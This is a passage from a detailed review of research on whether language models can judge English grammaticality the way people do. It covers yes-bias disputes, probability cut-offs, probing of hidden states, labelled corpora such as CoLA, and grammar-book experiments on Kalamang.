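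Changing the wording removed the bias toward "yes" from davinci3, which had been trained with RLHF, but not from davinci2, which hadn't. This also weakens any explanation that attributes davinci3's bias to RLHF.

The objection to the answer key complicates the claim that newer models beat people, because if the labels are doubtful, a higher score against them does not necessarily mean better knowledge of English. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) describes the result more carefully as superiority at judging "normative grammaticality", or applying the rules of standard English. Even so, a model that applies those rules better than most people can reject sentences, which the 2023 models could not do.

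### The charge of double standards

In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, the original researchers, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), argue that their critics had held people and models to different standards. People gave answers about one sentence at a time, while the models got credit for ranking two sentences by probability, which cannot be measured in people. They add that grammaticality is not a matter of degree, so ranking one sentence below another does not show that it is ungrammatical.

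To put the models in the same position as people, Leivada and colleagues looked for a single surprisal cut-off that could separate good sentences from bad ones. They reasoned that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, good sentences should fall below some value and bad ones above it. In the surprisals that Hu and colleagues had published, the best cut-off sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, close to what the models had scored when asked directly. Leivada and colleagues repeated the search for 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, using both the 80-sentence material and the much larger BLiMP collection. The best accuracies were between 55% and 61%.

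Leivada and colleagues also object to how Hu and colleagues scored the answers. Some models ignored the instruction to reply with C or N, giving replies such as "The teacher is going to teach a lesson on the Civil War". Hu and colleagues left these replies out of the analysis. When Leivada and colleagues counted them as wrong, people were more accurate than davinci2 and davinci3. But Hu and colleagues had already reported that those two models performed near chance, and the recoding does not overturn GPT-4's good results. The 2023 study had also excluded 14 people who failed attention checks but applied no similar exclusion to models.

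The odd replies show that a model can fail to follow the task without saying so, as when it answers a yes-or-no question with a remark about the Civil War. This is a problem for the argument Dentella and colleagues made in 2023 that the models must have been able to handle the task, because a chatbot that cannot complete a request is programmed to say so. Some of the wrong answers in 2023 could have come from the same failure, even when the model simply answered "yes".

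Leivada and colleagues also suggest that newer models may have been trained on the test, which was online and being discussed on social media by the time of the reply. That is possible, and ruling it out would require testing the models on new sentences.

Whether it is fair to test people and models differently depends on what the test is meant to show. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against assuming that a model that fails a task always lacks the ability being tested, since it may have failed at something else the task requires. They describe a dispute over sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. People had beaten language models on these sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

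In reply to this kind of argument, Leivada and colleagues say that people find judging sentences extremely easy, so it makes little sense to call the task demanding. Millière and Rathkopf answer that a task can be trivial for one system and hard for another. I think they are right when it comes to knowledge of grammar, and that a fair test of that knowledge should remove as many other demands as it can. But the argument about negative evidence is partly about judgment itself. A learner that has seen plenty of sentences labelled "ungrammatical" should be good at using that label, and a high score on sentence pairs does not show that it is.

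### Why no cut-off on probability can work

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues argued that no probability cut-off can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly, because probability also depends on the message. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge".

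A simplified version of their derivation shows how the two influences combine. Suppose a speaker wants to convey a message *m* and makes a grammatical slip with a small probability ε, and that K different slips are possible. The correct sentence then has a probability of about

(1 − ε) × P(m)

and a version with one particular slip has a probability of about

(1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The message term cancels out, which is why comparing the two members of a pair works. With ε = 1/100 and K = 10, the correct version is 1,000 times as likely as the faulty one, whether the sentence is about one moon or several.

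An ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one when the two express different messages. If people talk about the moon 10,000 times as often as about several moons, and a grammatical error makes a sentence 1,000 times less likely, then "The moon emerge" is ten times as likely as "The moons emerge". Any probability cut-off that accepted the grammatical sentence would also accept the ungrammatical one. Similarly, a good model might assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because Cordelia is a rare name.

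Sentence length is a further problem for judging grammaticality by a cut-off on raw probability. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If any ungrammatical sentence has a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less likely than it, so no cut-off can classify every sentence correctly.

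Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, as the theory predicts, because both depend on the message. Differences in probability within pairs also matched differences in how people rated the sentences. The theory also predicts that this match will be weaker when the two sentences differ more in meaning. That was generally true in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of it.

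This means the cut-off is not a valid objection to minimal pairs. It also answers the suggestion by Leivada and colleagues that models may prefer well-formed sentences merely because these are more common in the training text. The suggestion is true in a sense, but a model will rarely have seen the exact test sentences, so it must have learned something general from the common ones.

Even under this theory, however, a probability is not a judgment of grammaticality. A speaker judging whether "The moons emerge" is grammatical English has to set aside how odd it is to mention several moons. People can mostly do this, and a model that answers questions about grammar has to do it too. Models do contain information about grammaticality, which can be detected by *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity. However, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language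 models* (2026) found this information mixed with general acceptability. According to Lupyan, base models seem unable to turn such information into explicit judgments.

### GPT-4 against people

Dentella and colleagues published a second test in 2025, with new data they had collected in September 2023. They chose four of the original phenomena (anaphora, center embedding, comparatives and negative polarity) because the earlier models had done poorly on them. They asked Google's Bard and ChatGPT-4 to judge each of 40 sentences ten times, and reused the earlier answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and from people.

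ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time and people 76.1%, a statistically significant difference. It accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences. Half the sentences were grammatical, so its accuracy on the ungrammatical ones was about 67% (2 × 80.3 − 93.5). People did better than ChatGPT-4 on the ungrammatical sentences and worse on the grammatical ones.

ChatGPT-4 was much better than the 2023 models at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with a *d*′ of about 2.0 compared with roughly 0.5, even though the sentences were chosen for their difficulty. It still leaned toward "yes", which made up about 63% of its answers when it should have made up half. Dentella and colleagues say that ChatGPT-4 did not display the yes-bias of the other models, but they base this on its above-chance accuracy on ungrammatical sentences.

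The evidence that ChatGPT-4 was less stable than people is weaker. Its answer changed from one presentation of a sentence to the next 12.5% of the time, significantly more than the 9.6% for people. But out of ten answers to a sentence, the model gave an answer other than its most common one 1.03 times on average, compared with 0.81 times for people, and that difference was not significant. When the researchers counted only the most common answers, they found no significant difference in accuracy between ChatGPT-4 and people on either grammatical or ungrammatical sentences. Their analysis also shows no reliable change in the model's accuracy on ungrammatical sentences with repetition, although they write that it got worse.

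Dentella and colleagues attribute the improvement to model size, which they put at 1.5 trillion parameters for ChatGPT-4, 137 billion for Bard and 175 billion for ChatGPT-3.5. Their comparison can't establish this, because the three models also differed in training data and fine-tuning. The researchers also raise the possibility of prior exposure to the test, since they had put the material online before testing Bard and ChatGPT-4. But Bard did no better than ChatGPT-3.5, so having the sentences online was not enough by itself to produce a good score.

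The test gives mixed evidence on whether models fail to reject ungrammatical sentences. By late 2023, the best model rejected two-thirds of a set of deliberately difficult ungrammatical sentences. It still did worse than people, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the answer key counts singular "themselves" as an error.

### Judgments by later models

Later models make mistakes in both directions. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, to assess 16 sentences. It showed the opposite of a yes-bias, catching all 11 ungrammatical sentences, such as "Kim expects Saul to like herself", but rejecting three of the five that the researchers counted as grammatical.

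Sixteen sentences are very few, and some of the "grammatical" ones are strange. "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" works only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a robot with that name. Murphy and colleagues had no human participants, so we can't know how many English speakers would also have rejected it. In another task, the model sorted sentences by acceptability. It put only one of the ten sentences that the linguistics literature labels borderline in the right category.

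O3-mini-high also accepted some sentences that it should have rejected, such as "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense on reflection. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, report that readers tend to find a similar sentence, "More students have been to Russia than I have", acceptable. They attribute this to readers searching for a plausible sentence that the speaker might have meant. Because people make this mistake too, a model's acceptance of such a sentence is weak evidence that models lack human grammar.

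The model may have been repairing sentences in a similar way. It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which is one verb short, and when asked to draw the structure it added a second "met". *Explain-then-Process* (2025) describes the same behavior in several models. When asked which of two sentences is more acceptable, they often paraphrase or translate them first, which removes the feature that matters. A model that corrects a sentence before judging it is likely to accept it, even if the model has learned the rule.

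Language models still have difficulty with deeply nested clauses. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on the meaning of 360 sentences with up to six levels of nesting. As the nesting deepened, the models became less accurate and relied more on which events were plausible. Reasoning models did better but still sometimes chose a plausible reading over the one the grammar required. The questions were about meaning, but a reader who loses track of who did what will also struggle to notice a missing verb.

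More favourable results come from ratings of ordinary text. In *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) took 75 sentences from news, books and Wikipedia and made three damaged versions of each by translating it into another language and back with an old translation program. They used news and book sentences from 2025 to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. People and models rated how natural each sentence was, from 1 to 4. When the sentences were shown without pictures, the ratings by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's average ratings. For comparison, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.53 for the best of an earlier generation of networks in 2017, though on different sentences.

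The damaged sentences often have several faults, including faults of meaning, so much of the agreement may come from telling mangled text from good text, a cruder skill than noticing that "ever" is in the wrong clause. Correlation is also unaffected by general leniency, since a model that added half a point to every rating would correlate with people just as well.

Results from one of the weaker models in the study support the view that asking a model for ratings can hide what it has learned. The ratings llava-1.5-7b gave when asked correlated with people's ratings at only 0.39, while its average log-probability per word or word piece correlated with them at 0.74. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.79, so a capable small model can express what it has learned in an explicit rating.

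GPT-4 also did well on textbook constructions in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (Johnsen, 2025). Its ratings on a five-point scale matched the expected ones for all the English items involving questions such as "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" and for all those involving *parasitic gaps*, where one question word fills two empty places, as in "which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?" On a third construction, with parallel gaps in two joined clauses, its ratings matched 83% of the time in English and 29% in Norwegian.

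Johnsen compared the model's answers with expected answers rather than with people's answers. Some of the contrasts are also easy. For example, "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" is so garbled that a model could reject it without knowing the rule for questions. Finally, the study lists one type of sentence as ungrammatical when describing the method but treats it as generally well formed in the results.

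English is the easiest case, as the drop in Norwegian illustrates. Arčon and colleagues cite a ten-language test on which modern models made human-like judgments, though open models did much worse than closed ones.

Some recent models still have answer biases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some strongly favour "yes" and others "no", including models that reason before answering. The questions were about logic, so the size of the bias may differ for grammar. Because an average can hide a bias, the study scores each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions where "yes" is right and questions where "no" is right. Scored this way, davinci3 would get about 17% instead of 56% on the 2023 test, and ChatGPT-4 would get about 67% on the later one.

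Linguists can still find sentences that the best models misjudge. *M-GATE* (2026) consists of such sentences in many languages, some with few speakers. Linguists selected them because they were difficult for current models, so a low score is weak evidence of how often a model errs on ordinary sentences.

So it is no longer safe to say that models have a general bias toward calling English sentences grammatical. Several models since 2023 have rejected most plainly ungrammatical sentences. Their remaining errors include some that people also make and some rejections of sentences that most speakers might accept. None of these studies compares the strongest models of late 2026 with people on new, single sentences whose grammaticality native speakers agree on, so it is unknown whether those models still trail people on ungrammatical sentences, as ChatGPT-4 did.

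## What labelled sentences and grammar books add to a model's judgments

Developers can train a language model on sentences marked "acceptable" or "unacceptable", or put a grammar book in its prompt, while parents rarely give young children such explicit lessons. If the model's judgments then improve, it may have learned new grammar, or it may have learned to use grammar it had already picked up from ordinary text when judging sentences. The argument that negative evidence gives models an advantage relies on the first explanation, in which labels supply knowledge that children lack. The second explanation is more likely if a few labels are enough to improve the judgments, and if the improvement extends to kinds of error that the labels did not cover.

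### Sentences that linguists have labelled

The best-known collection of labelled sentences is CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) describe in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. It contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, labelled with the original authors' verdicts. For example, "They can sing" is labelled acceptable and "many evidence was provided" unacceptable. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable.

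CoLA leaves out sentences that break only schoolroom rules, such as the one against ending with a preposition. It also leaves out words with impossible endings, such as "arrivable", so it probably contains nothing like "eated". It does have many sentences that test which patterns a verb can take, the kind of rule that "Mom laughed the baby" breaks.

A model could get 70% of CoLA right by always answering "yes", so Warstadt and colleagues scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let H and F again be the shares of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that a model accepts, *g* the share of sentences that are acceptable, and *y* the share of "yes" answers. Then

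MCC = (H − F) × √(g(1 − g) / (y(1 − y)))

A model that accepts 90% of sentences at random would be right on 66% of CoLA, but its MCC would be 0 because it would accept good and bad sentences at the same rate (H = F). A model that accepts 90% of the good sentences and half of the bad ones is right 78% of the time and has an MCC of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect score.

People do not get a perfect score of 1 either. Five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the published label on 13% of them. Warstadt and colleagues attribute about two percentage points of this to scanning errors and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect.

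### What labels added in 2018

Warstadt and colleagues' networks are now outdated, but the comparisons between them are still useful. All the networks in the table below used a language model trained on 100 million words. Some then learned to tell real sentences from fakes, which were either sentences with shuffled words or the language model's own output. Some also trained on CoLA's labels. The table gives the best MCC for each type of network on new sentences from the 17 publications used for training and on sentences from six other publications.

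| Method | Same publications | Other publications |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the language model's score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Real and fake sentences | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| CoLA labels | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Real and fake sentences, then CoLA labels | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Average person | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Adding CoLA's labels to the real-or-fake training raised the score by 0.08 on sentences from the publications used in training and by 0.10 on sentences from other publications, so the gain was not limited to the kinds of sentence in the training set. But the material in the other publications was not entirely new, since the largest of them was a general syntax textbook. When Warstadt and colleagues divided the publications in different ways, the networks usually did worse on the ones they had not trained on, by as much as 0.16, so they had partly learned what particular linguists write about.

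Much of the benefit came from the first 300 of the 8,551 labelled sentences. Warstadt and colleagues took this to mean that the labels mainly taught the networks to use grammatical knowledge they already had. The arithmetic supports this interpretation, since 300 yes-or-no labels hold at most 300 bits of information, about as much as 38 typed characters, which is far too little to specify English grammar. However, scores kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, and Warstadt and colleagues expected ten times as many labels to help significantly, so the later labels may have taught some grammar too.

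CoLA has successors in several languages. *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus* (2021) applies the same method to Italian. *JCoLA* (Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2023) contains 10,020 Japanese sentences, 86% of them fairly simple examples from textbooks and handbooks and the rest from journal articles. Models handled local relations well, such as which objects a verb takes, but did worse when the related words were far apart. Warstadt and colleagues had found the same weakness in English five years earlier. MELA, the ten-language test on which modern models did well, includes no languages with little written text, according to Arčon and colleagues. Labels might matter most for such languages, because models have less text from which to learn their grammar.

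### Penalising errors during training

A classifier trained on CoLA only sorts sentences into acceptable and unacceptable. Researchers have also trained language models themselves on negative evidence, so that it affects what the models would write. The studies of text-only models in the previous sections did not compare a model trained on text alone with one trained on the same text plus negative examples, and this work adds that comparison.

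Noji (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, added incorrect words to the training as negative examples, such as "barks" in "The dogs barks". The models became more reliable on agreement and predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. But even with this direct negative evidence, they had trouble when a clause like "that the man sees" came between the subject and its verb, and extra training sentences with such clauses only partly helped.

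Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, produced their negative sentences automatically. They fitted a crude model that chooses each word from the two before it, and used it to write text that sounds right over short stretches but wanders off over longer ones. They then trained ordinary networks on real text while penalising them for predicting the crude model's text. If a network gives a word in a negative sentence the probability *p*, the penalty is proportional to

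−log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when the network gives a word a probability of 0.5 and only 0.01 when the probability is 0.01, so the training mostly lowers the probability of words that the network finds likely. On the hardest agreement sentences, networks trained with the penalty made up to 46% fewer errors than networks trained without it.

These networks received no new information about English, because the crude model had learned only from ordinary text. Wick and colleagues attribute the improvement to the penalty, which discourages networks from relying on misleading short sequences. In "John and Mary is in the room", for example, the sequence "Mary is" is common, so a network that relies on neighbouring words will prefer "is" to "are". Some of what looks like a benefit of negative evidence may therefore come from making better use of positive evidence.

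### Reading grammaticality from a model's hidden states

If base models already distinguish good sentences from bad ones, their internal calculations may contain traces of the distinction. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the sentence by the total. The labels affect the probe's weights but not the model.

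In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six base models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each one by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words, which produced sentences such as "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away." The probes learned to tell the originals from the damaged versions, and the researchers then tested them on collections of sentences that linguists had labelled.

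The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that did best on most of the tests. Each figure is how often, in percent, a randomly chosen acceptable sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, so guessing would give 50. One column scores sentences by the model's average log-probability per word or word piece, and the other scores them with the probe. The English figures are midpoints of the published ranges.

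| Test | Language | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English | 58 | 79 |
| CoLA | English | 64 | 80 |
| SyntaxGym | English | 52 | 69 |
| ScaLA | Swedish | 66 | 83 |
| BLiMP-NL | Dutch | 63 | 73 |
| ItaCoLA | Italian | 56 | 70 |
| RuCoLA | Russian | 47 | 65 |
| JCoLA | Japanese | 59 | 70 |
| SLING | Chinese | 58 | 67 |

The probe did better than probability on every test, though it had trained only on English. Probability's low scores are unsurprising because probability also depends on the message. The probe's advantage was smaller in weaker models. With the smallest Llama model, it did no better than probability in Japanese and barely better in Dutch and Italian. On Dutch minimal pairs, where the message stays nearly constant, probability beat the probe in all four models tested. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than those trained on English.

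The strongest evidence that the probe drew on existing knowledge is the kinds of error it could detect. It was trained on shuffled newspaper sentences, and random damage rarely produces a well-formed sentence with a single subtle fault, such as a question word moved out of an island. This training could hardly have taught it the rules for islands, yet the Gemma-2-9B probe scored 72 on BLiMP's island sentences, against 55 for probability. It scored 96 on agreement between words like "these" and their nouns, but only 67 on ellipsis, where part of a sentence is left unsaid.

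Random words damage the meaning of a sentence as well as its grammar, so the probe might have learned to detect any kind of oddness. To check this, Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which differ only in plausibility. The probe did substantially worse than probability on these pairs. A general oddness detector should have done well on both kinds of test, so this result makes the grammar findings more convincing.

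Wang and colleagues also gave each base model a few worked examples and then asked it whether a sentence was acceptable. The probe was more accurate than these answers for every model on every English test. The models' hidden states therefore contained information about grammaticality that the models did not or could not use when answering.

### Errors that the labels did not cover

Probes can also show how far labels for one rule help with another. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim trained probes on single grammatical patterns from BLiMP, such as one kind of agreement, and tested them on 40 patterns. They used 25 base models and counted a probe as successful if it was reliably more accurate than one trained with shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points.

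When Li and Kim read the hidden state at the end of the sentence, leaving out tests on the same phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by an average of only 2.2 percentage points. A probe that had learned only the pattern in its training set would have failed on the others. Labels for the same phenomenon still helped more, making probes about 6.6 points more accurate than labels for a different phenomenon did.

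Li and Kim also checked whether their probes were just measuring probability. They trained some probes on a misleading set, in which the ungrammatical sentences came from the most probable fifth and the grammatical ones from the least probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would then have classified grammatical sentences as ungrammatical. Average accuracy did not fall by more than 3.2 points in any model.

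In the five models with the clearest signals, successful probes were right only about two-thirds of the time on English sentences. Li and Kim deliberately chose the simplest possible probe, so this figure probably underestimates what the hidden states contain. Labelled examples from linguistics papers and a textbook were much more useful with a larger model, which had more to read out. Probes trained on them succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's patterns in a model with 14 million parameters and on 94% in one with 14 billion.

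### How a small labelled set can expose a distinction

Li and Kim average the hidden states of the grammatical sentences, average those of the ungrammatical ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states. To judge a new sentence, they multiply its hidden state by this direction, number by number, add up the products, and label the sentence grammatical if the total is positive.

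Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, one for how ordinary the message is and one for how well formed the sentence is. The values here are invented.

| Sentence | Ordinary message | Well formed |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | 4 | 1 |
| The moons emerge | −4 | 1 |
| The moon emerge | 4 | −1 |
| The moons emerges | −4 | −1 |

The average is (0, 1) for the grammatical sentences and (0, −1) for the ungrammatical ones, so the difference is (0, 2). Because its first number is 0, how ordinary the message is doesn't affect the total, though it would affect the sentence's probability. If "I eated an apple" has the hidden state (5, −0.7), its total is 0 × 5 + 2 × (−0.7) = −1.4, so the probe classifies it as ungrammatical, even though none of the four labelled sentences had anything to do with "eated".

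Four labels are enough here because prediction training has already given well-formed sentences something in common. The labels only identify which number to look at. If the hidden states did not separate the two kinds of sentence, no set of labels could produce a probe that worked on new errors. Real hidden states have thousands of unnamed numbers, so a real probe needs more examples. Li and Kim used 1,600, and Wang and colleagues used tens of thousands.

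A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Li and Kim point out that nobody has established how a model separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The training text may also have contained some labelled errors, so they suggest repeating the work on a model with carefully controlled training text. Wang and colleagues' models were trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, so their results don't show that a model could learn the distinction from the amount of language a child receives.

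### Judgments after training that contains none

If labels mainly give access to existing knowledge, other kinds of training might do the same. Lupyan reports a preliminary observation consistent with this. The base models that seemed unable to judge sentences explicitly could write implausible ones on request, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write ungrammatical ones. The ability to separate grammar from meaning appeared after fine-tuning on small sets of instructions and answers, such as Databricks's Dolly-15k, which Lupyan says include no grammaticality judgments.

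This would fit well with the probe results. Once fine-tuning has taught a model to answer a question rather than continue it as if it were part of an exam paper, the model could draw on what its hidden states already contain, and would not need labelled sentences.

But Lupyan mentions the tests in a few sentences of a commentary and gives no scores, sample sizes or list of sentences. We therefore can't tell whether the tuned models judged the sentences well or only started giving answers. A model can answer without judging well. The GPT-3 models that Dentella and colleagues tested, for example, came close to saying "yes" to everything. Lupyan also doesn't explain how anyone established that the instructions contain no judgments. Dolly-15k is public, so anyone could search it for questions about grammar and proofreading.

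The observation justifies a proper experiment, but little more. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on Dolly-15k, after removing anything about grammar, and a second copy on the same data plus 300 labelled sentences from CoLA. They would then ask both copies to judge the grammar of new sentences, half of them ungrammatical. If the copies did equally well, the labels would have added nothing beyond what the model gains from practice at answering questions.

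Lupyan also thinks linguists give such judgments too much weight, because a five-year-old can use language very well without being able to say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. This is a fair point about what counts as knowing a language.

### A grammar book for a language the model has not seen

Dentella and colleagues stress that corrections to children rarely include a reason. Grammar books are full of reasons, so they can be used to test whether reasons help a model. Kalamang, a Papuan language documented only recently, suits such a test better than English, which models have already learned so much of. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn to translate Kalamang from a single grammar book in its prompt.

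Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which part of the book was responsible. They separated its Kalamang examples, which come with English translations, from its explanations, which make up about four-fifths of the words. They then gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the examples, the explanations, or the whole book. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much a translation's letters and words overlap with those of a reference translation.

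| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples made no real difference to translation from Kalamang into English. It slightly improved translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt. The explanations also contain Kalamang words, which may be why they were better than no help. For Guarani, which Gemini could already translate to some extent, the explanations lowered the English-to-Guarani score from 26.6 with no help to 19.3.

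Translation depends heavily on vocabulary, so Aycock and colleagues also tested grammar more directly. They asked Gemini to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a version with two neighbouring words swapped, two random words swapped or all the words shuffled. In English, Gemini was right at least 99% of the time. In Kalamang, it did poorly on neighbouring swaps with every prompt, scoring only about seven points higher than with no help. Across the three tests, Gemini did as well with the examples alone as with the whole book, or better by up to five points. On shuffled sentences, it scored up to 18 points higher with the examples alone than with the explanations alone.

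The best results came from combining the examples with a list, compiled by linguists for a database, of Kalamang's main features, such as its word order. This beat the examples alone by up to three points and the whole book by up to eight. Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical information if it comes in a suitable form. The evidence for this is thin, because the set had only 100 sentences, so three points is three sentences. None of the researchers speaks Kalamang, so some of the altered sentences may also have been grammatical.

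Most of what Gemini learned about Kalamang thus came from positive evidence. The model had little or no earlier knowledge of the language, so the examples must have added something new, but not enough for it to reliably detect when two neighbouring words were in the wrong order.

### When an explanation helps

Other experiments have found much larger benefits from explanations. For *LINGGYM*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025; not the POSH-Bench group) took 19,612 example sentences from grammars of 18 little-studied languages, including Kalamang. They removed a word from each sentence and asked models to choose it from four options. Some prompts contained only the sentence. Others added a *gloss*, which gives the meaning or grammatical role of each part of a word, then the book's explanation of the point the sentence illustrates, and finally an English translation.

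| In the prompt | Qwen2.5 32B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 38.7% | 39.6% |
| + gloss | 46.8% | 48.2% |
| + explanation | 61.0% | 65.5% |
| + translation | 78.3% | 81.2% |

The models scored above the 25% expected from guessing even when given only the sentence, perhaps because they had trained on the books, which are freely available online. The explanation added 14 points for Qwen2.5 and 17 for DeepSeek-R1. A translation provides some of the same benefit. For two smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, the explanation added 12 to 14 points without a translation in the prompt but only about 4.5 with one.

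The main difference from the Kalamang experiment is probably how relevant the text in the prompt was. Yang and colleagues gave the model the one paragraph that explained the sentence it was given, while Aycock and colleagues gave it 500 pages in which it had to find the right passage. *Explain-then-Process* supports this with English minimal pairs that had been difficult for GPT-4o. GPT-4o chose the grammatical sentence 90.2% of the time when the prompt explained the rule at issue, compared with 75.8% when it explained an unrelated rule and 77.8% when it included all the explanations together, as in a textbook.

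For English, a relevant explanation seems to work by telling the model what to look at. Language models had written the explanations, so the rules were not new to models in general. However, the instructions for writing them included a few sentence pairs labelled "good" and "bad", so some information from labels may have reached GPT-4o indirectly. Explanations can also mislead. On sentences testing which objects a verb takes, the older GPT-3.5 scored 69.7% with the unrelated rule but only 46.7% with the right one, slightly worse than guessing.

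LingGym asks a model to find a missing word rather than judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The model can often find the word from its meaning, which is why translations help so much. The best model's errors suggest that it relied on meaning even when it needed grammar to choose correctly. In one Moloko sentence, about "my three goats that you gave to me", it chose a form meaning "give to you" over the correct "give to me". A closer test of whether a model can apply grammar rules would give it only the paragraph on Kalamang word order and ask it again about the sentences with two neighbouring words swapped.
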